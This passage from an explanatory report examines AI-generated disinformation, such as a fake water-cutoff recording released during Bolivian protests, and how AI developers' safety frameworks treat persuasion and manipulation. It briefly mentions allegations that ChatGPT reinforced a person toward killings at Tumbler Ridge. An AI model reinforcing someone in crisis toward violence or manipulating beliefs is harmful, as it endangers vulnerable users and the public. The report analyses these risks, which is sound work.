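Dark Clark's activity in Bolivia came closest to incitement in a tense setting. During anti-government protests in May 2026, the operators released a fake recording of a state water company employee claiming that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off La Paz's water supply. The government denied the claim. Johnson's report on the operation mentions no attack that followed.

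A rumour like this could plausibly start a riot, as a false story on Facebook did in Mandalay in 2014. A recorded voice may be more convincing than a written rumour, but the difference can't be estimated without evidence of how people in La Paz responded. The AI images from the English riots of 2024 are also not evidence that AI brought anyone onto the streets.

Better evidence would have to come from the people involved. Police could ask suspects what they had seen or heard before they joined a riot, and check their phones for fake recordings or messages from automated accounts. They would also need to check when each message arrived, because a fake received on the way to a riot may have affected where someone went or what he did there, but one received the next day cannot have. To assess AI as a coordination aid, investigators would also need to learn whether fake accounts had made people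 expect a larger crowd.

### Persuasion in developers' safety frameworks

AI developers publish safety frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and the precautions they will take if a model has them. OpenAI's first, from December 2023, listed persuasion along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and the ability of models to act autonomously. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from the list and said it would deal with the risk through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on using them for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The reports on Dark Clark and similar operations are part of that work.

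Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale.

Investigators can find a campaign only after it has begun, and only if it uses the company's own service. Testing a model before release can reveal a dangerous ability before anyone misuses it, but only if the test is reliable. The nine automated persuasion tests that Dementaviciute and colleagues compared often ranked the same models very differently, so whether a model crosses a threshold may depend on which test its developer chooses.

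Both frameworks are also designed for very large harms. OpenAI's April 2025 version defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Even if plaintiffs proved that ChatGPT had caused all the killings at Tumbler Ridge, the harm would be far below that level. Protection against individual reinforcement therefore depends mainly on how a company trains its chatbot to respond to people in crisis and on when the company alerts the police.
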